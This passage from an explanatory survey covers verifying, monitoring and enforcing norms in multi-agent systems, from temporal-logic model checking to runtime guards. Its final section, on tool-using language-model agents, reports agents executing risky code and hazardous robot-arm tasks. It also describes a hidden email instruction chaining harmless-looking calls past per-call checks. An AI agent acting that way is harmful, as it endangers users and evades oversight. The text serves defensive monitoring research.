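is true there. For two fines, the designer puts a second copy of the formula inside the first, so that it has to be true one step after the first violation. No run of the corridor satisfies the result, since A cannot go back and enter again. If the count starts later in a run, the formula also has to look back, because a norm that came into force earlier may still be pending.

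A second logic, ATLS, extends ATL in the same way. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤0 F pastA is false in this example because B may never move, so A cannot be sure of getting past without a fine. But ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤{fineA} F pastA is true, since A can enter at once and pay the fine. A designer might take this as a sign that the norm is unfair to A. ATLS assumes that someone has already divided any group norm and its sanction among the individual agents.

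### What the checks cost

Computer scientists measure the cost of model checking by the size of the model, |M|, and the length of the formula, |φ|. The size of a model is roughly its number of states and transitions. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* gives these worst-case results, in which CTL* is the logic that contains both CTL and LTL:

| Logic | Difficulty | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | PTIME-complete | O(\|M\| × \|φ\|) |
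| ATL | PTIME-complete | polynomial |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2^O(\|φ\|) × O(\|M\|) |
| CTL* | PSPACE-complete | 2^O(\|φ\|) × O(\|M\|²) |
| CTLS and ATLS, after an update | PSPACE-complete | exponential in the worst case with known methods |

PTIME-complete problems are solvable in polynomial time. PSPACE-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, but all known methods can take exponential time.

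For CTL, doubling the size of either the model or the formula at most roughly doubles the checking time. For LTL, doubling the model has the same effect, but each extra operator in the formula may multiply the time. This matters most for the consistency check, which tests whether agents can obey all the norms together. To check ten LTL norms for consistency, the designer has to join them into one long formula, but ten separate short formulas are enough to test whether agents can break each one.

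A check whose running time is a low-degree polynomial in the size of the model can still be slow if the model is enormous. With ten robots instead of two, the corridor has 59,049 states and 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 transitions, so even a CTL check may take nearly 300,000 times as long.

Checking norms with the sanction logics takes a lot of computation, partly because conditional norms act as a memory. Alechina and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard by using paths that first set truth values for a list of propositions, with prohibitions that penalise a path for contradicting any of those values later. With 20 norms that can each be in force or not, there are 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, and the checker may have to distinguish all of them.

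Checking sanction bounds by translating them into ordinary temporal logic takes time exponential in the length of the formula, or possibly doubly exponential if several norms share a sanction. Alechina and colleagues mention another algorithm that is exponential only in the sanction bound and polynomial in the size of the model. For each state, it records the minimal combinations of sanctions incurred on paths from there. There may be several, since one fineA is neither a lighter nor a heavier sanction than one fineB. This algorithm seems the better choice when the model is large and the designer cares about only a few fines.

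*On the Logic of Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) presents Normative Temporal Logic, which designers can use to compare several norms on one model. For a norm η, the logic replaces CTL's A and E with O_η and P_η, which mean "on all runs that obey η" and "on some run that obeys η". In the corridor example, O_η G ¬(inA ∧ inB) means that robots A and B are never inside together on any run that obeys η. This formula is false if η only gives B priority, because A may still drive in once B is inside. It becomes true if η also forbids each robot to enter while the other is inside.

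Checking such formulas is easiest when the designer lists every state of the model and specifies every norm that the formula mentions. The problem is then P-complete. It is EXPTIME-hard when the designer gives only a compact description of the model, such as a short program, and leaves the norms open. A compact description makes checking harder because a few lines of code can describe a very large model, such as the whole corridor with ten robots. When the norms are open, the checker also has to consider possible norms as well as possible runs.

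### What if some agents disobey?

So far, enforcement has applied to every agent. But messages get lost, some agents gain by cheating, and a computer virus may ignore the norms without gaining anything. Ågotnes and colleagues study how many agents must obey, and which ones, for the objective to hold. To model obedience by a coalition C alone, they delete only the forbidden transitions that members of C cause. C is sufficient if the objective holds whenever all members of C obey, whether or not other agents do. C is necessary if the objective holds only when all members of C obey.

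Their main example is the conference with one printer, two scanners and three computers. The four participants take turns, and their tasks require different equipment:

- *a* needs the printer and a computer.
- *b* needs the printer and a scanner.
- *c* needs a scanner and a computer.
- *d* needs only a scanner.

Everyone already follows some basic rules, such as not taking equipment they don't need. The norm under test requires anyone who holds everything they need to release it at their next turn. The objective is that, at every point, each participant will again have everything they need at some later time. Whether it holds depends on who obeys:

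| Who obeys | Objective met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *b*, *c*, *d* | no | *a* can keep the printer forever, so *b* never gets it |
| *a*, *c*, *d* | no | *b* can keep the printer forever, so *a* never gets it |
| *a*, *b* | no | *c* and *d* can keep both scanners, so *b* never gets one |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | yes | *d* can keep only one of the scanners |
| *a*, *b*, *d* | yes | *c* can keep only one of the scanners |
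| everyone | yes | all the equipment circulates |

So *a* and *b* are both necessary, but they are sufficient only together with *c* or *d*. For universal objectives like this one, the necessary agents are always those who belong to every sufficient coalition.

The resilience of a norm is the largest number of agents who can disobey without defeating the objective, whoever they are. Here it is 0, since *a* alone can defeat the objective. If *a* goes home, compliance by any two of the remaining three is enough, so the resilience rises to 1. If all four participants are present but each needs only a computer, it is 2, because two people can keep a computer each while the other two share the third.

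Such numbers do not capture every requirement. Ågotnes and colleagues imagine a plant that stays cool as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. One can use their logic to state such a condition directly and to test whether it describes exactly the coalitions whose compliance is enough to meet the requirement.

### When more obedience makes things worse

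More obedience can also defeat an objective. At the conference, it is possible for *b* never to have everything *b* needs if only *b* obeys, but not if *a* and *c* obey too. Ågotnes and colleagues do not explain why a designer would want *b* to be unlucky, but the corridor provides a more natural case. Suppose each robot may enter only when the other is already past, and the designer has two objectives:

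| Who obeys | The robots never meet | Both robots can get past |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | no | yes |
| only A | yes | yes |
| only B | yes | yes |
| both | yes | no |

If only one robot obeys, it waits until the other is past, so they never meet. If both obey, they wait forever and also never meet. Either robot is therefore sufficient by itself for the objective that they never meet, and neither is necessary. No coalition is sufficient for the objective that both can get past, because it fails when both obey, although it is met in three of the four rows.

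This explains why it is hard to test whether a coalition is sufficient. For a universal objective, the designer only has to check the case in which nobody outside the coalition obeys, which takes polynomial time. More obedience only removes runs, and that cannot make a universal objective fail. For other objectives, the designer may also have to check every larger coalition that contains it. If 5 agents out of 25 are known to be reliable, there are 2²⁰ cases.

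In general, the problem is co-NP-complete. A single larger coalition for which the objective fails is enough to confirm a negative answer, and a CTL model checker can test a given coalition quickly, but no known method finds such a coalition quickly in every case. To prove that the problem is co-NP-hard, Ågotnes and colleagues turn a formula of propositional logic into a system with one agent for each variable. Whether an agent obeys determines whether the system can reach a state that represents its variable being true. The objective then holds regardless of who obeys if and only if the formula is true for all values of its variables, and testing that is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

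The approach assumes that each agent either always obeys or is free to disobey at every step. Knobbout and Dastani's types of obedience make finer distinctions. Ågotnes and colleagues also describe a logic by French and colleagues that counts illegal steps instead of disobedient agents. It tests, for example, whether a property would still hold after a single illegal step. Counting steps is probably better for agents that mean to obey but occasionally make mistakes.

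### Constructing norms automatically

If a set of norms fails these checks, the designer can revise it by hand or have a program search for a better one. Shoham and Tennenholtz studied this problem for their social laws and proved that deciding whether a useful law exists is NP-complete, as Alechina and colleagues report in their 2022 paper on synthesising norms with memory.

The 2022 method turns the search for a norm into a search for a strategy. It adds an imaginary agent, agent 0, which chooses at each step which actions to forbid to which agents at the next step. A suitable norm exists exactly when agent 0 has a strategy that makes the objective true, and that strategy can be translated directly into a norm.

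Checking is more complicated when the objective is itself about strategies, because in ordinary ATL* agents can replace their earlier strategies whenever the formula introduces new ones. Alechina and colleagues therefore use ATL* with strategy contexts, which keeps agent 0's strategy fixed while the other agents choose theirs.

In their example, agent 1 can only wait, while agent 2 can wait or ask. If agent 2 asks, there is work at the next moment, and if both wait, there is rest. The objective is that agent 1 can always have two consecutive moments of rest after work:

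⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G(work → X(rest ∧ X rest)).

Without a norm, agent 2 can ask at every step and keep agent 1 from ever resting. A norm can meet the objective by forbidding agent 2 from asking during the two steps after each moment of work. The norm needs memory because the first and second moments of rest after work look the same.

The search takes at most doubly exponential time if some group must be able to achieve something, and at most triply exponential time if a group must be prevented from achieving something, because the norm then has to work against every strategy the group might choose.

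Alechina and colleagues also consider the case where there are already too many norms, and ask which to remove so that a new objective becomes true. With ten norms there are only 1,024 subsets to try, but each requires an ATL* check. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so its worst cases take doubly exponential time in the length of the objective.

A program can also synthesise Galimullin and Kuijer's social laws. These may be easier to read than an automaton because their conditions can directly express what must remain possible.

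A program may also find several norms that meet the objective. The designer can choose between them by comparing their costs, as in *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*. If every ban has the same cost, the norm with the lowest cost is the one that forbids least. The choice can also depend on whether the designer compares the cost of the worst step or the average cost. For example, a short lockdown in a pandemic has a high cost while it lasts but may have a low average cost.

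An agent's costs may be private information, so it could exaggerate them to avoid a ban. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) treats synthesis as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people have no reason to lie. It encodes an ATL objective as constraints on variables, one for each combination of a state and a part of the objective. A variable is 1 if that part is true in that state under the law, and 0 otherwise.

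Bulling and Dastani (2016) address incentives differently, by assuming that the designer knows the agents' preferences and looking for norms that secure the objective in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Knowing the preferences makes sanctions easier to assess, because the designer can work out whether an agent would rather pay a fine than comply. Alechina and colleagues make no assumptions about preferences, since different organisations may have written the agents in an open system.

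Most of these methods look for norms that work if everyone obeys, or if obeying is in everyone's interest. A designer who trusts only some of the agents can instead look for a norm that works as long as those agents obey. Ågotnes and colleagues show that deciding whether such a norm exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than testing a norm the designer already has. The program has to find a norm that works no matter which of the other agents obey.

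## Detecting and preventing violations while the system runs

A monitor watches a single run and has only its history to go on, so it cannot always tell yet whether the run will comply. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* takes three verdicts on a history from research on runtime verification, the checking of programs while they run:

- **Violated:** no continuation of the history complies with the norm.
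- **Satisfied:** every continuation complies.
- **Undecided:** some continuations comply and others do not.

In the corridor, the possible verdicts depend on the norm:

| Norm | Violated | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| The robots are never both in the corridor (state-based) | once they are both in it | once one robot is past and they have not met |
| The robots never enter together (action-based) | once they have done so | once one robot has entered alone |
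| B is past after six steps (deadline) | if B is still before the corridor after five steps, or in it after six | once B is past, at step 6 or earlier |
| B eventually gets past (liveness) | never | once B is past |

The verdict is "undecided" in all other cases.

These verdicts rely on the model. A monitor can declare the first norm satisfied only because the robots in the model cannot reverse. The survey's own definition covers every possible sequence of facts, including those the system cannot produce. Under that definition, neither of the first two norms could ever count as satisfied, and both verdicts on the deadline would have to wait until step 6. Using the model therefore allows earlier verdicts, but they may be wrong if the model is, for example if someone pushes a robot back into the corridor.

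For some norms, every history is undecided. Suppose the lamp over the corridor must keep flashing green forever, which is G F green in LTL. A monitor could never report that this norm has been violated or fulfilled, because whatever the lamp has done so far, it may still go dark for good or keep flashing forever.

For any LTL norm, a program can construct a finite machine that reads the history and gives each verdict as early as possible. According to the survey, the machine's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

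### What a monitor can tell apart

So far, the monitor has observed every state in the history, but real monitors often observe less. Bulling and colleagues model a monitor as a function m that maps the actual run r to m(r), the set of all runs that could have happened given what the monitor observed. An ideal monitor returns only r, and a blind one returns all runs of the system.

The monitor detects a violation if every run in m(r) violates the norm, and it detects compliance if every run in m(r) complies. If m(r) contains runs of both kinds, the monitor detects neither. The three verdicts on a history are the special case in which the monitor has observed exactly the first k steps and returns all runs that begin with them.

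A monitor is sound for a norm if every violation it detects is real, and complete if it detects every violation. Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sufficient if it is both. Soundness is guaranteed if m(r) always contains r, since r then violates the norm whenever every run in m(r) does. A faulty camera that mistakes a trolley for robot A may rule out the run that really happened and report a violation that didn't occur.

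Completeness is harder to achieve. The simplest monitors that Bulling and colleagues study check whether a run satisfies a single LTL formula. Unless every run complies with the norm or every run violates it, such a monitor is sufficient only if its formula is equivalent to the norm or its negation. A complicated norm therefore needs an equally complicated monitor, or several simple ones.

Suppose exactly one robot must enter the corridor at the first step. One sensor reports whether A enters at that step, and another reports whether B does:

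| First step | Sensor for A | Sensor for B | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither robot enters | no | no | violated |
| Only A enters | yes | no | met |
| Only B enters | no | yes | met |
| Both enter | yes | yes | violated |

Neither sensor can detect a violation alone, because each of its answers fits one run that complies and one that does not. Together they distinguish all four cases. Formally, the combined monitor returns the runs in both sensors' sets. By contrast, a single sensor that reports whether both robots enter would detect the violation in the last row but could not tell the first row from the two in the middle.

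Bulling and colleagues also sort monitors by how many successive states they examine. A state monitor checks a property of single states, a transition monitor compares two successive states, and a sequence monitor compares any fixed number. Each can have a condition that limits when it can observe. A speed camera, for instance, can check a car's speed only while the car is in front of it.

In the corridor, the three kinds differ as follows:

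| Norm | Monitors that are sufficient |
|---|---|
| The robots are never both in the corridor | one state monitor |
| The robots never enter together | one transition monitor, or three state monitors together |
| Each robot pauses in the corridor at most once | one sequence monitor per robot, each comparing three successive states |

Three state monitors are enough to report a violation of the norm in the second row, even though the ban on entering together has no state-based version. The robots have entered together exactly when the run visits (in, in) but neither (in, before) nor (before, in). A state-based norm can only forbid states, whereas a set of monitors can also use the fact that a state did not occur. The last norm needs three states because a robot that pauses twice in the corridor is there for at least three states in a row. No number of state and transition monitors is enough,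 because a run with one such pause and a run with two can contain the same states and transitions.

Bulling and colleagues consider the norm that combines priority for B with the ban on meeting. The state monitor G(pastA → pastB) detects some violations, since A can get past before B only by breaking the norm, but it misses the run on which the robots enter together and leave together. A combination of three transition monitors is sufficient. They check whether, in the step in which A enters the corridor, B stays before it, stays in it, or enters too.

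Alone, none of these three detects anything. The formula of the first is

G((beforeA ∧ X inA) → (beforeB ∧ X beforeB)).

This is true both if A jumps the queue and if A never enters. It is false if A enters either while B is still there or after B has left. Using all three monitors removes the ambiguity. All three formulas are true if A never enters, and all are false if A enters as B leaves or later. If exactly one is true, A has broken the norm.

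Deciding whether a given set of monitors is sufficient is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether the available monitors include a sufficient set. Checking an LTL norm on the model is also PSPACE-complete.

These monitors are idealised in that they receive the whole infinite run, so the state monitor G ¬pastB counts as sufficient for the norm that B must eventually get past. In practice, this monitor could never report a violation, because it would first have to observe the entire run.

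### Replacing a norm that a monitor cannot check

If the available monitors are insufficient, the designer can get better ones or change the norm. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to find the best replacement for a conditional norm. Every violation of the replacement must also violate the original, so that no agent is punished for behaviour the original allows. The best replacement is the one that misses the fewest violations of the original, among the norms that meet this condition and that the monitor can check.

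In their example, cars must not exceed 60 mph on a stretch of road. Cars there travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph, and the camera can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70. The best replacement forbids speeds above 70. Drivers at 70 go unpunished, but no driver at 60 is fined.

The general method uses two versions of each part of the norm. The inner version φ⁻ is true when the monitor can be certain of φ, and the outer version φ⁺ is true when the monitor cannot rule φ out. Leaving out the sanctions, the replacements are:

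- (cond, O(φ), d) becomes (cond⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻).
- (cond, P(φ), d) becomes (cond⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺).

When the facts are uncertain, the agent gets the benefit of the doubt. An obligation or prohibition comes into force only when its condition is certainly true. The agent meets an obligation as soon as φ might be true, and breaks it only if the deadline has certainly arrived. It breaks a prohibition only if φ is certainly true, and the prohibition ends as soon as the deadline might have arrived.

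Consider the norm that A must stay out of the corridor between a red flash and a green one. Suppose the monitor sees the lamp, but its only other sensor reports whether the corridor is occupied, not by whom. It can then never be certain that A is inside, so the best replacement forbids nothing. With a second sensor that shows whether B is still waiting outside, the monitor can infer that A is inside if the corridor is occupied while B waits. The replacement becomes

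(red, P(occupied ∧ beforeB), green).

The monitor catches A if A enters while B is waiting. It misses the violation if A drives in while B is already inside and leaves before B does, even though this case is more dangerous. A designer who sees this may decide to pay for a third sensor.

A replacement can also report a violation later than it happened. For example, if the monitor recognises a deadline late, the agent may have missed it several steps earlier. This delay is harmless if the fine is fixed, but not if it depends on when the violation happened.

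Alechina and colleagues require the replacement to work in every system that fits the background knowledge, such as the fact that a robot is in only one place at a time. A replacement made for one particular model might rely on a coincidence. For example, if a warning light happened to come on before every red flash, a monitor could use the light instead of the flash, but this would fail if someone changed the wiring.

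Their method takes exponential time in the worst case because it goes through every possible combination of answers to the monitor's queries. They show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, every method takes exponential time on some inputs.

### Inferring actions that nobody saw

Sometimes the designer can change neither the norm nor the sensors. A market regulator, for instance, cannot change trading law to suit its monitoring software. For such cases, *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) describes a monitor that infers unobserved actions from the observed ones.

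In their example, three robots move between six offices, and no robot may move into an office that another robot occupies. Robot 1 starts in office *a*, robot 2 in *d* and robot 3 in *e*. Cameras cover only some of the connecting corridors. At the first step, a camera sees robot 1 move from *a* to *b*, while robots 2 and 3 both move unseen into *a*. At the second step, a camera sees robot 3 move from *a* to *b*.

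The monitor can now reconstruct the first step. Robot 3 must have moved from *e* to *a*, which robot 1 occupied when the step began, so robot 3 broke the norm. Robot 2 could have moved only to *a* or *e*, which were both occupied, so it broke the norm too, although the monitor does not know which office it entered.

Criado and Such tested this in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots that moved at random. They compared a monitor that uses reconstruction with one that uses only the actions it sees:

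| Share of corridors with cameras | Violations detected without reconstruction | Violations detected with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

These figures are for a fast method that considers each unseen robot separately. A full method considers all combinations of unseen actions, but it takes exponential time and did barely better in small buildings. Its advantage was clearer in randomly generated scenarios with several norms, where some actions were possible only if other agents acted at the same time. In the smaller of these scenarios, when the monitor had a 40 per cent chance of seeing each action, the full method detected 56 per cent of violations, the fast method 45 per cent, and the monitor without reconstruction 32 per cent.

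Reconstruction is only as reliable as the monitor's description of what agents can do. If robot 2 could also have stayed in *d*, the monitor would have reported a violation by robot 2 without proof.

Criado's *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems* presents a monitor that chooses where to look by selecting which of its limited resources to deploy. In simulations and benchmark tests, it detected more violations than other methods that are fast enough to use, and slightly fewer than optimal methods that are too slow.

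### Guards and how far they must look ahead

A monitor reports violations, while a guard prevents them by deciding after each history which next states to allow. Alechina and colleagues (2015) say that a guard enforces a norm if every run it allows complies with the norm and it always allows at least one next state. Enforcement is perfect if the guard also allows every compliant run.

A guard can perfectly enforce the ban on both robots being in the corridor by refusing (in, in) and allowing everything else. It looks only one step ahead and always has a move it can allow, because the robots can always stay where they are.

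Looking one step ahead is not enough if agents cannot wait. The 2015 paper has an example with six states, which we can picture as a robot at a fork that can neither stop nor reverse. The left lane leads into a forbidden area on the third step, and the right lane leads to a yard where the robot can stay. A guard that looks two steps ahead finds no violation in the left lane, so it allows the robot to enter. One step later, it finds that every continuation leads into the forbidden area, and it has no next state left to allow. The guard needs to look three steps ahead to block the left lane at the fork.

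A longer lane would require a longer lookahead. Alechina and colleagues report that, for some LTL norms, a guard has to look as far ahead as the longest path that visits no state twice. In the corridor this path has four steps, since each robot can advance twice. With ten robots it has 20 steps, and the guard has many more paths to examine.

For norms that forbid states, the designer can avoid this by running in advance the same repeated deletion that tests whether agents can obey all the norms. The deleted states are those from which a violation is unavoidable. At the fork, these are the forbidden area and the whole left lane. The guard then needs to look only one step ahead, because it blocks any move into a state on this list. Computing the list takes polynomial time, but the designer has to compute it again whenever the model changes.

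Liveness norms are different, because a guard can enforce them only by also excluding some compliant runs. In the paper's two-state example, the system starts in s₀ and must eventually move to s₁, where it stays. The possible guards compare as follows:

| Guard | Runs it allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always allows waiting | every run, including s₀ s₀ s₀ … | does not enforce the norm |
| Forces the move at once | only s₀ s₁ s₁ … | enforces the norm but excludes every run that waits |
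| Allows at most n waits | the runs that wait between 0 and n times | enforces the norm but excludes longer waits |

This norm has no best guard, because for any limit n the designer chooses, a limit of n + 1 would also enforce the norm and allow one more compliant run.

To choose a limit, the designer can calculate the fewest steps in which the system can meet the norm. B needs two steps to get past the corridor, so any limit of two or more is feasible. The limit must then stay fixed. In the paper's definition, the guard's window moves forward with the history, which can fail when the shortest path has more than one step. For example, if a guard checks at every step only that B could still get past the corridor within the next two steps, it would let B stay in the corridor forever, because from there B could always get past in two steps.

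The survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* describes two kinds of automata from computer security for enforcing norms. A truncation automaton halts the system when an agent attempts a forbidden action, which is enough to enforce safety norms. An edit automaton can also suppress an action and let the system continue, or insert actions, so it can enforce norms such as G F green, on which a monitor can never reach a verdict. For example, it could insert a flash whenever the lamp has been dark for 100 steps.

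### Agent-programming frameworks

Several programming frameworks have monitoring or enforcement built in. The survey compares them by the kinds of norm they can express:

| Framework | Style | How it treats norms |
|---|---|---|
| AMELI | actions | Regiments norms about the messages agents may send, in institutions specified with ISLANDER |
| 2OPL | states | Observes actions, computes their effects, then blocks the violation or adds a sanction |
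| NPL/NOPL | behaviour | Handles obligations with conditions and deadlines, by regimentation or sanctions |
| THOMAS | behaviour | Handles conditional norms with deadlines, sanctions and rewards |
| An extension of AgentSpeak(L) | behaviour | Lets each agent adopt norms with deadlines and choose its plans accordingly |

In the last framework, the norms are part of the agent's own program, so the framework works only for agents written with it. The other frameworks put the norms in separate software between the agents and their environment, which suits systems whose agents come from different developers.

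The frameworks also differ in who imposes a sanction. In 2OPL, the organisation's program does so. In NPL, a sanction is an obligation on some agent to punish the offender, and that agent can violate the obligation too. Frameworks also differ in what they monitor. S-MOISE+ informs agents of their obligations and stops some forbidden actions, but its manager does not detect when an agent neglects an obligation.

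### Rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a payment service or a program that runs code. Software between the agent and its tools can check each call before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing such checks. A rule has a trigger, one or more conditions to check, and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the software asks the user for permission. Other responses are to stop the agent, make it reconsider or carry out a prescribed action.

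Most AgentSpec rules are action-based because their conditions depend on the current state and the action the agent is about to take. Rules triggered by a change of state depend only on the new state, so they are state-based. Conditions are ordinary program functions, so a programmer could write one that examines earlier steps, but the language has no temporal operators for this.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on three kinds of agent, including a coding agent. They gave it 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and wrote rules for these categories by hand. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. The paper states that AgentSpec intercepts over 90 per cent of unsafe executions, but the rules flagged 79 per cent of all attempts, or 91 per cent excluding two categories in which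 the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw.

The second agent controlled a simulated robot arm. Without rules, it carried out hazardous tasks in nine of ten categories, at rates from 15 per cent for electric shocks to 79 per cent for breakages. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 59 to 54 per cent. One rule lets the arm pour liquid only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. This reverses the usual default, since pouring onto anything the designer forgot to list is forbidden. In the third test, a self-driving system complied with the rules in all eight scenarios taken from a collection of traffic violations.

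These results show that people can write suitable rules for known risks, but they don't show how well those rules cover new ones. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a sample of the cases. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code in the remaining cases and 71 per cent of the robot arm's hazards, and they prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Current models would probably write better rules.

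A more basic limitation of checking one call at a time is that an instruction hidden in an email can lead an agent through a series of calls that each look ordinary but together cause harm. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) identifies this limitation in AgentSpec and two similar systems, Progent and GuardAgent, and proposes also checking the whole history against temporal rules.

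Several systems from 2026 take this behaviour-based approach:

- *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one language both to enforce rules during a run and to evaluate records afterwards. It can distinguish an agent that searched for evidence before answering from one that gave the same answer without searching.
- *VIGIL* (2026) keeps the familiar form of access-control rules but applies them to the whole run. It turns each decision into a single query to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all be true.
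- *MENTOR* uses LTL for the order of calls and separate constraints for their arguments. When it blocks a call, it suggests a call the agent must make first or corrects the arguments. It can also intervene earlier, by making the model less likely to generate unsafe calls.

A rule written in a temporal language may simply forbid a set of states. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that finds temporal logic to be the dominant specification language in this field, gives the example G(¬auth → ¬access), which forbids access to data in any state where the agent has not authenticated itself. A rule that checks each state separately would work just as well here.

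Tasks for language-model agents usually end, which makes some norms easier to enforce. For example, a requirement to notify the customer at some point is a liveness norm in an endless run, but in a task that ends, the end acts as a deadline. MENTOR's rules can include duties that the agent must fulfil before it declares the task done, so the software can reject "done" until then. It cannot force the agent to finish, but it suggests calls that would bring the agent closer to finishing.

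The remaining difficulty is establishing what happened. Tool outputs are often in ordinary language, so MENTOR uses another language model to label them with the facts its formulas need. A wrong label can make the monitor exclude the actual run, in which case its verdicts may be unsound. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* also treats trustworthy records of where data came from as a prerequisite for enforcing rules about history.
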